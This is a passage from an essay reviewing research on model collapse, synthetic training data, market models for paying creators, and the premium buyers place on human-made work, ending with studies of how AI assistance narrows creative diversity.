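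Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is partly because they use "model collapse" to mean different things. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions across 28 papers. Three define collapse as a catastrophic rise, any rise, or unlimited growth in a model's error on real data. Four describe changes in what the model generates, where variance shrinks to nothing, whole categories vanish or blur together, rare cases disappear, or invented material appears. The eighth defines collapse as extra data improving the model less than they used to.

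In one experiment with generated faces, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same graph as showing that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

This also helps explain why recent reviews are still alarming. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that recovery from it is nearly impossible. The warning about small proportions is easier to reconcile with the experiments above if "collapse" includes any lasting loss of performance.

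Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that synthetic data are unlikely to make future models useless. They expect models to lose some rare content, but say that nobody knows how much or how fast. This loss is the definition of model collapse that matters for the training-data version of the argument, because a developer might pay for variety only if its models were losing it.

### Filtering the output

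Developers can also check synthetic data before training on it. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that this kind of verification lets developers keep scaling up with synthetic data. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, tried it on an image model trained on only 500 handwritten digits. They generated new digits, discarded those a verifier rejected, retrained the model on the rest and repeated the process. After 40 rounds, the model's digits looked about as sharp as those of a model trained on 60,000 real images, whereas without the verifier they degenerated.

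The drawback is that the model's estimates eventually match the verifier's. Suppose the true average of some quantity is 10 and the verifier's estimate is 10.2. Filtering improves a model that starts at 12 by moving its estimate to 10.2, but worsens a model that has already reached 10.1. A stricter filter changes how quickly the estimate reaches 10.2, but not the final value.

A program can verify arithmetic without error, but the verifier for fiction is a person or another model with preferences. Repeated filtering would make the stories converge on those preferences, much as preference training narrows a model's writing. A developer that wants varied fiction needs judges who disagree, so there may be more work in rating stories than in writing them.

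### How much human data is enough?

In practice, new human and synthetic text arrive together, and developers can't reliably tell them apart. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) notes that theorists had paid this case little attention. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) solves it for bell curves. The model is trained without labels showing which samples are real, and each new batch is added to the earlier data. The result depends on a sum with one term per round, which is the real share of the new batch multiplied by the batch's share of the whole pool. The model converges on the true curve if and only if this sum grows without limit.

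If batches are of equal size, each new batch's share of the pool is roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If 1% of every batch is real, the sum is 1% of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so 1% is enough. The real share can even decline towards zero if it does so slowly enough. If it fell to 1/*t* in round *t*, the sum would be 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below a fixed limit, so the real data would not be enough.

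In this theorem, "enough" means enough eventually, however many rounds that takes. As long as less than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimated average improves about as fast as it would with real data alone, and halving its squared error requires doubling the number of rounds. If 90% is synthetic, the same equations imply that halving the error requires about 32 times as many rounds. Human data can therefore save a developer a lot of time even when they are not strictly necessary.

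Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preventing Model Collapse* that an earlier proof understated how much human data is required, because its measure of error becomes meaningless when a model can produce very many different outputs. To guarantee that error keeps shrinking as the number of possible outputs *n* grows, they need a ratio of human to synthetic data that grows slightly faster than *n*²·⁵, where the earlier method suggested *n*. That ratio would be absurdly large for a language model. But the theorem shows only that it is sufficient, and a model might remain stable with far less human data.

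A footnote in their paper is more relevant to writers than the ratio, because it allows "human data" to mean any data from a fixed outside distribution. Turgeman and Tirer's real samples likewise all come from one unchanging curve. In both proofs, then, people contribute more data from the same source, not new ideas.

In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) study many models that learn from each other. A model remains reliable if everything it learns can be traced to a stable source. Human data are one such source, and an old model that nobody updates is another. If a company trained one good model on human writing in 2022 and never changed it, later models could use its output as their stable source. They would inherit its mistakes and gaps, but the mistakes would not keep growing.

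The share of web pages written entirely by people is shrinking. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of the web pages that crawlers can reach contained text that AI had written or edited. The estimate is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages and corrects for AI detectors' errors. The AI share has been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, almost twice as fast as in the two years before. At that rate it would reach half around the end of 2029, and newly published pages would presumably get there sooner.

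AI text is also less common on well-connected sites. It appeared on 11.6% of pages on the most connected sites, compared with 27.5% on the least connected ones, such as those of small businesses. A developer worried about model collapse could favour the most connected sites. For now, human text is plentiful, and much of it is free to collect.

### What developers do with synthetic data

Marchi and colleagues report that developers already train on synthetic data routinely, because the supply of good human text has not kept up with the size of the models. Developers' methods differ a good deal from those used in the copying experiments.

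One way to make synthetic training data is to have a model rewrite existing web pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares ways of doing this, including turning a page into a tutorial, and one of its runs produced more than 10 million documents. The facts still come from whoever wrote the page, so rewriting gets more use out of old human text. Another way is to generate data around invented people. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes a tool for producing synthetic data, cites NVIDIA's collections of synthetic personas, whose traits match their distribution in a real population. A third way is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's answers.

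Developers train models in mathematics and programming on tasks with checkable answers. A model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The developer needs problems and a reliable way to mark answers, but nobody has to write out a solution. Yi and colleagues point out that many important kinds of work have no such way to mark answers.

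This method can also produce ideas that nobody has had before, such as the unit distance proof and the Jacobian counterexample. A developer can train its next model on them without paying a mathematician for the ideas.

Checking alone doesn't guarantee breadth, however. *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery* (2026) analyses a generator that repeatedly samples from itself and keeps whatever a verifier accepts. Even in a simple bell-curve setting, the generator is very unlikely to produce valid samples outside the region where its samples are already concentrated. The paper presents this as a reason to design better search algorithms, which most developers would also try before paying for new human work.

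### Archive, news and new ideas

"AI needs human data" can mean at least three things, and only one of them helps the argument.

Developers need an archive of the books, articles and web pages that people wrote before AI text became common. Most of the evidence on model collapse concerns this need. The models in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment saw 10% of the old Wikipedia text again, and those in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment saw the old stories that had accumulated. Schaeffer and colleagues observe that the leading developers already have such an archive. Developers may owe money to the people who wrote it, but that would be payment for past work.

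AI developers also need up-to-date information about the world. A model cannot work out last night's election result from text written last year. A person or an instrument has to observe it, so developers have a lasting reason to pay for reporting and measurement. But reporters are valuable here because they observe events first-hand and report them accurately, and agreement among them about the result is more useful than original views on it.

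The third possible need is for new human ideas, such as kinds of story, argument or design that a model with access to the archive and the news would not produce. If developers need these, people's wider range of ideas would have a lasting market. People as a group produce more varied ideas than models do, which suggests that they have something developers could buy. Some ideas that developers once collected for free may also become scarce, since Stack Overflow, where programmers answered each other's questions without charge, lost much of its traffic after chatbots spread.

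None of the collapse experiments measures the need for new human work. A direct test would train two models on the same archive and the same news, adding several years of new human fiction, essays and designs for one model and an equal amount of filtered synthetic work for the other. If the first model then produced better or more varied work, the difference would show what the new human ideas were worth to the developer, though it might be small. Skobelev and colleagues used about 3,000 human answers to bring small models close to human variety on opinion surveys, and supplying that many answers would not provide many people with a living.

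### The originality penalty

Even if developers need original work, they may not pay well for it. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, examine this with a model of a market in which creators own their work and a single AI developer buys it for training. There is a best answer to whatever users will ask, and each creator's work is an imperfect attempt at it:

work = best answer + own error + (conformity × shared error).

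Effort reduces a creator's own error. The shared error is a fashion or prejudice that affects everyone to some degree. Conformity is near zero for highly original creators and high for imitators. The developer combines all the work into an estimate of the best answer and earns more when the estimate is more precise.

In a simple example, each unit of an original creator's effort adds $100 to the developer's revenue. The first unit costs the creator almost nothing, and each further unit costs $1 more than the one before. The best amount for society is 100 units, because the next one would cost more than it adds. But the developer has to offer one price for all the units. To get 50 units it must pay $50 for each, and to get one more it must raise the price on the other 50 as well. The developer therefore earns the most by stopping at 50 units, half the ideal amount.

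Imitators lose less than original creators. Their work repeats the same shared error, so more of it adds little once the developer has plenty, but the next unit quickly becomes more valuable when the developer cuts back. In a large market of similar imitators, a cut of 21% makes the next unit worth about 1.6 times as much, and the developer cuts no further. These imitators therefore end up at about 79% of the ideal effort, compared with about 50% for original creators. Dai and colleagues call this difference the originality penalty.

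Original work can still earn far more than imitation, even though it falls further short of the ideal effort. Suppose the ideal effort is 100 units for an original creator but only 10 for an imitator, whose work is mostly redundant. The original creator then supplies 50 units at $50 each and earns $2,500, while the imitator supplies about 7.9 units at $7.90 each and earns about $62. Dai and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming a lower price for original work.

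The result depends on there being only one buyer, since several developers bidding against each other would push the price up. The model also assumes that the developer can measure each creator's effort and originality, and that original work is no harder to produce than imitation, which most people who have tried it would doubt. Finally, it assumes there is one best answer, so originality means not sharing other people's mistakes. The model therefore covers the statistical reason for valuing variety, that scattered errors cancel, but not the value of asking a new question.

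### The curse of precision

Dai and colleagues then model the market over time, with two changes. The developer now seeks only immediate profit, and it must offer everyone the same price because it can't tell who is original. As the AI improves, imitators rely on it more heavily, so the error they share grows and their work becomes even more redundant.

Suppose there are nine imitators for every original creator, and the imitators' work is almost worthless to the developer. If the original creator's work is worth $100 a unit and the developer pays everyone the same price, it can offer at most about $10 a unit without losing money on the group. That low price discourages everyone, but original creators may have better-paid work elsewhere. If they leave, only imitators remain, and no amount of their work can raise the AI's precision above a fixed ceiling. With the model's other quantities set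 to 1, the ceiling is 1 if imitators ignore the AI, and 0.62 if their shared error grows in step with the AI's precision.

A good model undermines the supply of the human work that made it good, which is called the curse of precision. This problem differs from ordinary model collapse because the developer keeps buying new human work.

Original creators leave mainly because the developer pays a single price for all work. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a developer able to recognise original work could keep its creators by paying them well. Measures such as EDGE already score how far a text departs from a pool of texts, so a developer could at least try to pay by originality. But developers could also train models to score well on a reliable measure, so original creators' pay is at risk with or without one.

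### Selling through an intermediary

The proposed remedy is an organisation that negotiates for all creators together, much as ASCAP and BMI do for songwriters. It would pay each creator a price high enough to bring out the ideal effort, and use fixed fees to divide the gains. The figures below are for the example with one original creator, ignoring running costs and giving both sides equal bargaining power.

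| | Developer sets the price | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Units of effort | 50 | 100 |
| Value to the developer | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Payment to the creator | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| Creator's gain after the cost of effort | $1,250 | $2,500 |
| Developer's profit | $2,500 | $2,500 |

The unit price under the intermediary is $100, which would give the creator the whole $10,000 and leave the developer with nothing. To correct this, the creator pays a fixed fee of $2,500. Because the extra work is worth more than it costs, the creator gains twice as much and the developer loses nothing.

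With many creators, the intermediary would divide their share of the gains according to how much each contributes, so the most original would get the most. It would therefore need to know how original each creator is, which the developer could not find out. Dai and colleagues assume the intermediary knows this and call the proposal a first step. Creators would probably also need an exemption from antitrust law to bargain together.

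### What developers have actually paid for

In 2025 a US court ruled on a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic. According to Dai and colleagues, the court found that training on books the company had bought was fair use, which requires no permission, but downloading books from pirate websites was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The payment was for copies already taken, and the amount did not depend on a book's quality.

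The ruling matters more than the sum for anyone hoping to sell new work. If other courts follow it, a developer that wants a new novel for training can buy one copy in a shop and pay the author no more than any other reader does, however badly it needs the book. The law is not settled. A judge in a similar case against Meta also ruled for the company, but said that the authors might have won with better evidence.

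In licensing deals, AI developers mostly pay for archives, news and large volumes of work. The Wall Street Journal valued its owner News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years, for access to current and archived journalism. In the same year, HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per book to license older non-fiction titles to an AI company for three years. At that rate, an author would need 20 eligible books to receive $50,000 every three years.

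*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) describes how Shutterstock, a seller of stock images, divides its AI licensing revenue among contributors according to how much each has supplied. Under this rule, a thousand similar photos of sunsets earn more than one picture unlike any other. The rule also gives people a reason to upload AI images in bulk, which would pollute the data the developer is paying for.

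Chaimanowong proposes that platforms pay extra for the kinds of work that viewers want and AI undersupplies, without trying to detect who used AI. In his model, AI is free to use but undirected, so it produces too many works in some niches and too few in others. Each work's income depends on the ratio of viewers to works in its niche. In one version, income is proportional to the square root of that ratio, so a work in a niche with four times as many viewers per work earns twice as much. Variety earns money in this model because it meets demand, and a person who makes something new that nobody wants earns nothing.

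Developers also pay experts to write difficult tasks, along with the answers or marking schemes that training requires. Mercor, a company that recruits these experts, put its average pay at more than $85 an hour in October 2025. This is the best pay on offer for new human work in training, and it goes mainly to expertise, such as a doctor's or lawyer's ability to tell whether an answer is right. Some originality helps, because a task is useful only if current models fail it, and ten experts who think of the same way to make a model fail contribute little more than one would. Once models pass that kind of task, the developer has no reason to buy more of it.

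## Estimating what buyers pay for human origin

Some buyers may want a thing because a person made it, whatever AI can do. Imas's *What will be scarce?* (April 2026) turns this human-origin version of the argument into a forecast for the whole economy, in four steps:

1. AI makes most goods cheap to produce, so their prices fall.
2. Lower prices leave people with more to spend, much as a pay rise would.
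3. As people get richer, they spend a growing share of their money on things in which the human provider matters, such as teaching, care, restaurants and art.
4. Jobs follow the money into this relational sector.

The precedent is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and now employs fewer than 2%. Food became cheaper, but people could eat only so much, so they spent a growing share of their income on manufactured goods and later on services. Imas relies on the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of such shifts to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. He also notes that American households in the top fifth by income spend about 4.3 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, and the ratio is much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education.

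These facts support the idea that richer people want different things, but not that they want humans to provide them. For most of the last century no machine could teach a class or nurse a patient, so anyone who wanted more teaching or care had to hire somebody. Step 3 requires buyers to keep choosing humans once AI offers the same service. Restrepo's model assumes they mostly won't, even for therapy.

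Imas opens with the example of Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. But the company said that ceramic cups and better seats, as well as handwritten notes, kept customers in its cafés, so the example can't show how much the baristas themselves were worth.

Imas expects spending and jobs to move towards the relational sector, but he says labour's share of all income may well shrink, though not to zero. He limits this forecast to rich countries and worries about poorer ones that live by producing commodities for export. Even in a rich country, people need money to buy human services. In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Imas and the economist Philip Trammell in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. Patel pointed out that baristas will spend part of their pay on machine-made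 goods, but machines won't buy coffee from them. The money returns to human workers only if the machines' owners, or people who receive some of the owners' income, spend it on human services.

### Wanting what others can't have

Imas explains step 3 partly by a taste for exclusivity. People want a thing more when others want it and can't have it. Getting richer doesn't satisfy that desire, because it depends on comparison with others. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) tested this in four experiments with real money.

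In the first experiment, 118 people could buy a T-shirt made specially for the laboratory. They bid in the same way as the buyers in the computer games market. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to decide who could not take part, so the exclusions gave no information about the shirt's quality.

| Participants | Item | Effect of excluding others |
|---|---|---|
| 118, in a laboratory | T-shirt | Median bid rose from $2.50 to $5; average rose by nearly 50% |
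| 274, in laboratory auctions | T-shirt | Average bid was nearly 60% higher when two people in a group of six could not bid |
| 446, online | Art print | Average bid rose by 19% when three others risked exclusion instead of one, if those others wanted the print at least as much |
| 100, online | Art print | Median bid rose from $4 to $6 |

Only the median in the first experiment supports the claim in Imas's essay that willingness to pay roughly doubled. The other increases were smaller, but still large given that the product itself did not change.

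The increase seems to occur because other people want the item and can't have it. In the auctions, bids rose much less when the experimenters excluded the people who liked the shirt least. In the third experiment, bids did not rise among participants who knew that the others wanted the print less than they did.

None of the four experiments compared human work with AI work, and a taste for exclusivity doesn't automatically favour people. Imas and Madarász mention limited-edition products such as sneakers, which sell for 800% to 1,000% more than similar versions, and a beach house can satisfy the same taste. The taste creates work for people only if buyers regard human work as exclusive more readily than AI work.

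### Art prints by people and by AI

Imas and Graelin Mandel tested that link by asking people to bid for art prints described as made with or without AI, and as the only copy or one of many. Imas's essay reports that being the only copy added 44% to the value of human work and 21% to the value of AI work. In the interview with Patel, however, Imas said that the price of the human print fell a lot when there were 500 copies, but that there was "no difference" for the AI print.

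The two accounts would be compatible if the 21% gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In both, uniqueness matters more for human work, but they differ on how much more. If the AI print gains 21%, uniqueness raises the price of the human print relative to the AI one by 19%, since 1.44 ÷ 1.21 is 1.19. If the AI print gains nothing, the relative increase is 44%.

Either figure measures only what exclusivity adds, not the whole premium for human origin. Exclusivity also does little to help an artist whose work can be copied. If a print sells for $10 when there are many copies, the only copy would sell for $14.40, but 500 copies would bring in $5,000. Most novelists and musicians live by selling copies, so they can't collect the exclusivity premium without giving up most of their sales. A therapist or tutor already gives each hour to one client. Demand for exclusivity therefore favours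 personal services over the creative works that the exploration version is mostly about.

### Trammell's reply

Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, accepts that people will want some things from other people, and he shows how far even a mild preference could go. His example gives each person's benefit from *K* machine-made goods and *L* goods that only people can provide as

10 × (1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ),

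where e is about 2.72. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 units of benefit, and human-provided goods at most 1. But people have a fixed number of hours to offer, while machines can multiply. Eventually everyone has so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing, and nearly all spending goes to people.

Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero, partly because machines will also produce goods that don't exist yet. In the interview with Patel, he imagined asking a Mongolian of the distant past, who knew only of horses, yurts, yogurt and singers, what people would buy once automation had made everything cheap. The Mongolian might predict that people would get all the horses and yogurt they could use and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people got richer, invented thousands of other things to buy and still spend almost nothing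 on singers.

A small extension of Trammell's formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that *L* stays at 1 and each new kind of machine-made good can add another 10 units of benefit. Prices follow the benefit of one more unit of each good, and machines divide their output equally among the kinds.

| Machine output | Kinds of machine-made goods | Share of spending on people |
|---|---|---|
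| 1 | 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 2 | 35% |
| 10 | 3 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 1% |

With no new kinds of goods, a tenfold rise in machine output raises the share of spending on people from 9% to 99%. Two new kinds bring the share back to 9%, and nine cut it to 1%. The size of the relational sector therefore depends heavily on how novel AI's products are. If AI keeps offering slight variations on what people already own, they will tire of its products and spend more on each other, but they may keep buying them if AI keeps inventing things they are eager to try.

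In the last row of the table, an hour of human work buys as many machine-made goods as in the first, with more kinds to choose from. The worker is no poorer, but the economy is so much larger that the worker's share of it is much smaller.

People can also invent new kinds of human service, but their limited hours restrict the gain. If they divided the same hours among ever more kinds, total spending on people in this example could rise by a factor of at most 2.7, which would lift the 1% in the last row to less than 3%. A person who invents a new machine-made good might earn a fee for the idea, but most spending on the good would still go to the machines' owners.

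Both effects have already appeared in computing. The number of transistors has multiplied by trillions, yet computing's share of the economy has declined, according to research by the economist Chad Jones that Patel cites. New uses can reverse such a decline. Patel notes that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had become available.

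### Can comparing rich and poor settle the dispute?

Imas points to what billionaires buy today, such as handmade clothes and food picked and cooked by hand. Trammell replied in a comment on the essay that this compares rich and poor people who can buy the same range of goods. Rich people have probably spent more on human performers than poor people have since the Dark Ages, and average incomes are now hundreds of times higher, yet performers' share of all spending is still close to zero. An American on $40,000 a year doesn't spend like a medieval lord with the same purchasing power, because the American can buy things that the lord couldn't.

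The economist Joachim Hubmer finds that richer households spend a larger share of their budget on labour-intensive goods and services, but also that changes in technology have pushed labour's share of income down. Imas uses the first finding to argue that demand will shift towards work done by people, and Trammell uses the second to argue that technology can cancel that shift.

They also disagree about what to count. The American arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1% of the economy, and its wages come to less than 0.6%, according to Trammell. Imas includes education, care, hospitality and various local services, which together employ nearly 50 million people in the US. Human contact might matter in these jobs, but the employment figure doesn't measure how many customers would keep paying for it. In the interview, Imas acknowledged that nobody has the data to sort relational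 jobs from others. He suggested asking customers what they would pay for a fully automated service and for one in which a person still does a single task, such as delivering the diagnosis at a medical appointment.

Trammell describes another way the premium could disappear. Today most work produces things that take up little of the buyer's time. If people's only remaining advantage is the human touch, customers have to spend time with them to enjoy it, which leaves less time for other things. He argues that people who prefer driverless taxis wouldn't take a human-driven one even if it were free. In his formula for this case, buyers want no human entertainment once an hour of machine entertainment is better. But the formula leaves out any desire for variety, and a person who prefers films may still want to see a play now and then.

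### What people say and what they pay

In a survey by *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many experiments that showed participants the same work under different labels. Participants liked a painting less and rated it less beautiful, profound and valuable when it was labeled as AI-made, even when they said they couldn't tell human and AI works apart. The usual explanations are that people value a maker's effort, a connection with the maker and the experience of a human mind.

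People can behave quite differently when they spend their own money. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people part of a short story labelled as written by a person or an AI. Readers could give up some of their pay, or do a routine transcription task, to read the ending. Those who saw the AI label thought the story was more predictable and less authentic, but they gave up as much money and time as the others. Yet almost 40% of participants said they would have paid less for an AI story. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found no premium for human-designed computer games.

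In real bids, people did offer more for human-made art prints, so the premium probably depends on what they are buying. A reader who wants to know how a story ends wants the text regardless of who wrote it, but the owner of a print displays it for years and may enjoy telling visitors who made it.

What buyers pay for human origin also depends on how the seller presents the choice. Columbia Business School describes experiments with 28 images. Half were less famous pictures by well-known artists, including Gauguin and Warhol, and half were AI imitations of their styles. Participants valued images with an AI label 62% lower, but a human label added value only when people saw the image next to AI-labelled work. A gallery that sells only human art might therefore gain little from labelling it as human.

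### When buyers can't tell the difference

In a test before the main experiments at Columbia, participants generally couldn't distinguish the human images from the AI ones, even when they felt sure they could. This creates two problems for anyone forecasting sales from surveys.

First, respondents may be rejecting an AI product they imagine to be worse than it is. They say they would avoid AI music because they expect to notice and dislike it. According to the subtitle of *Beauty Is Human*, when people love AI-generated art, "They Think a Human Made It". A person can therefore keep believing that only people make moving art while enjoying art made by AI.

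Second, even a sincere preference for human work is worth money only if buyers can trust the label. Suppose a listener would pay $1 extra for a song made by a person. If half of the songs sold as human-made come from AI, the label is worth 50 cents to that listener. Dishonest sellers also collect the 50 cents, which encourages more sellers to mislabel AI songs. Human musicians would then depend on live performance, where the audience can see them, or on a trustworthy certifier, whose fees would come out of the premium.

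### AI music on Deezer

The streaming service Deezer, which detects and labels AI tracks, receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, a Hungarian report from July 2026. On the busiest days in June, these made up more than half of new uploads. Yet AI music accounts for only 1% to 3% of plays, and up to 85% of the plays of AI tracks in 2025 may have been fraudulent, mostly attempts to collect royalties without real listeners. If fraud was as common in 2026, genuine listening to AI music could be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays.

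Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that Deezer has excluded more than 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations since it began detecting AI music. A song that the service never recommends will have few listeners, whether a person or an AI made it, so low play counts are weak evidence that listeners reject AI music. New tracks also compete with decades of older music, and most new songs by unknown human musicians get hardly any plays either. A fairer test would recommend new AI and human tracks equally often, with labels, to a random group of listeners and count how many of each kind they skip or save.

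Listeners say they care whether music is made by humans. In a poll of 9,000 people in eight countries, 80% wanted labels on AI music and 69% thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods (Wendel 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Among people who use streaming services, 74% did not think they had any fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's own data show that 57% do. If the two groups are comparable, at least 31% of listeners are wrong about their own playlists, because the two figures add up to 131%.

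These listeners evidently liked the tracks enough to keep them. Some may delete them when they learn that AI made them, which would mean they do prefer human music but lacked the information to act on that preference. Before the end of 2026, Deezer plans to launch a switch that removes AI music from search results. The number of people who turn it on will be better evidence than the poll that people care, but because the switch is free, it won't show how much they would pay.

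### Labels on books

The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, offers authors a mark that certifies a book as human-authored. Such a mark could solve the problem of trust, but Abel and Johnson's results give some reason to doubt that it would raise sales. Readers in their experiment complained about the AI story but paid the same for it. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that self-published novels with substantial AI text already sell well, but most buyers probably didn't know about the AI, so those sales don't show whether a label would have put them off.

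Human artists lost sales in the stock image marketplace even though it labelled AI work. But a company that needs a picture for a brochure has little reason to care who made it, while fans often feel attached to a novelist. A bookseller could measure what readers will pay for human origin by showing the human-origin mark to a random half of the visitors to each book's page and comparing sales at several prices. If an ebook sold as well at $5.50 with the mark as at $5 without it, human origin would be worth 50 cents a copy.

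### Being human and being original

A barista can earn the premium for human origin without doing anything original. Suppose customers will pay 50 cents more for a coffee if a person serves it. A barista who serves 40 customers an hour adds $20 an hour to the café's revenue, even if every coffee tastes the same as the machine's. A therapist who sees one client an hour would need a premium of $20 a session to add as much.

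When people object that not everyone can be an artist, Imas replies that workers in the relational sector don't need to be Picasso, as long as their involvement makes a product feel as if somebody made it for someone. But work that almost anyone can do attracts competition. If millions of people lose other jobs and become baristas, cafés can hire them for much less than the $20 they add. In the interview with Patel, Imas gives the example of telephone operators who lost their jobs to automation between 1920 and 1940 and found other work, but at lower pay.

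Someone who invents advertising slogans and never signs them earns money for originality and nothing for being human, so an AI that writes equally good slogans can take the job. Fans may pay a famous novelist both for originality and for being human. Exclusivity is a separate quality, since the only copy of a dull painting is exclusive without being original.

An experiment could separate what buyers pay for originality from what they pay for human origin by selling original and conventional works of both kinds, human-made and AI-made, each accurately labeled with who or what made it.

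| | Conventional | Original |
|---|---|---|
| By AI | $5 | $7 |
| By a person, if the premiums are separate | $8 | $10 |
| By a person, if they reinforce each other | $8 | $13 |

In these invented figures, human origin adds $3 to a conventional work, and originality adds $2 to an AI work. If the original human work sells for $10, the two premiums add up, and originality is worth the same $2 from a person as from an AI. If it sells for $13, originality is worth $5 from a person and $2 from an AI. Human novelty would then have a value of its own even if AI were equally original. None of the experiments on human origin described here measured the difference between these two originality premiums.

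## Checking whether human variety survives the use of AI

A buyer who pays extra for human originality may not get it if the person asked a chatbot for ideas. Most of the comparisons so far are between people working without AI and AI working alone. But many people who sell writing or designs now use AI, and the exploration version of the argument holds only if they stay different from one another when they do.

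Many later studies build on the experiment in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories, at first without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

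| Change compared with writing alone | One AI idea available | Five AI ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (fit for the audience, prospects as a book) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, as a share of the range among unassisted stories | +10.7% | +8.9% |

The increase in similarity was under one point on a 100-point scale. It looks larger in the table because the unassisted stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points.

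Writers who had done poorly on an earlier creativity test gained the most. When they had five AI ideas available, readers rated their stories up to 26.6% better written and about as creative as the strongest writers' stories. The strongest writers gained almost nothing, though they asked for AI ideas just as often.

### Who bears the loss?

Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that harms the group. Suppose Ana and Ben each earn $100 for a story. Using AI improves a writer's story and adds $20 to that writer's pay, but it also makes the stories on sale more alike. Bored readers then pay each writer $15 less for every writer who uses AI.

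| | Ana earns | Ben earns | Range of stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither uses AI | $100 | $100 | Wide |
| Only Ana uses AI | $105 | $85 | Narrower |
| Both use AI | $90 | $90 | Narrowest |

Ana and Ben each earn $5 more by using AI, whatever the other does. So both use it, and both end up $10 worse off than if neither had. Scientists face a similar choice when moving to a data-rich topic brings them citations but narrows their field.

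Doshi and Hauser measured the better ratings and the greater similarity, but not any drop in what readers pay, such as the $15 in this example. If readers got less variety but paid the same, Ana and Ben would each earn $120 and have no reason to regret using AI.

Azad and Baten model another possibility, in which similarity costs only the people who use AI. A user's expected loss is

value of being distinctive × (1 − e^(−Δ × other users)),

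where Δ measures how much more two AI outputs overlap than two human ones. Suppose that AI improves a story by $10, being distinctive is worth $30 and Δ is 0.05. Using AI then pays as long as no more than eight others do. If nine writers use it, each gains only 11 cents, whereas four users would gain $5.82 each. Writers who avoid AI lose nothing, so this market keeps some unassisted work without any outside help. But if AI improved each story by more than $30, everyone would use it however many others did.

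### How the loss grows with adoption

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, measured what happens as more people use the same AI. Their participants wrote very short stories or proposed explanations for odd events, such as stars vanishing one by one. If a share *x* of people use AI, the average difference between two works in the pool is

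(1 − *x*)² × *H* + *x*² × *A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × *M*,

where *H* is the average difference between two unassisted works, *A* between two AI-assisted works, and *M* between one of each.

Suppose that *H* is 100, *A* is 50 and *M* is 90. When the first 10% of people adopt AI, diversity falls only from 100 to 97.7, because the adopters' work differs from most of the pool. When the last 10% adopt it, diversity falls from 57.7 to 50. A trial in which only a small share of people use AI would therefore underestimate the eventual loss. If *M* were 110, diversity would rise slightly at first, to 101.3. Several of the measured curves peaked at partial adoption, mostly when the AI drew on five models and many personas.

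Most of these curves come from mixing works by people assigned to use AI with works by people assigned to work alone. In a further test, new participants chose whether to accept help from GPT-5.4 with the odd events. In the table, 1 is the result when everyone works alone, and each row includes the people who declined help.

| Help on offer | Share who accepted | Diversity | Quality | Time spent |
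|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50% | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| A draft to edit | 53% | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| Ideas, with the person writing the answer | 67% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The kind of AI help that improved quality and saved time the most also reduced variety the most, so a person who cares about quality and speed has good reason to choose it. With only 50 people in each row, the small differences may be due to chance, but the result for copying is large.

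### Where should the person contribute?

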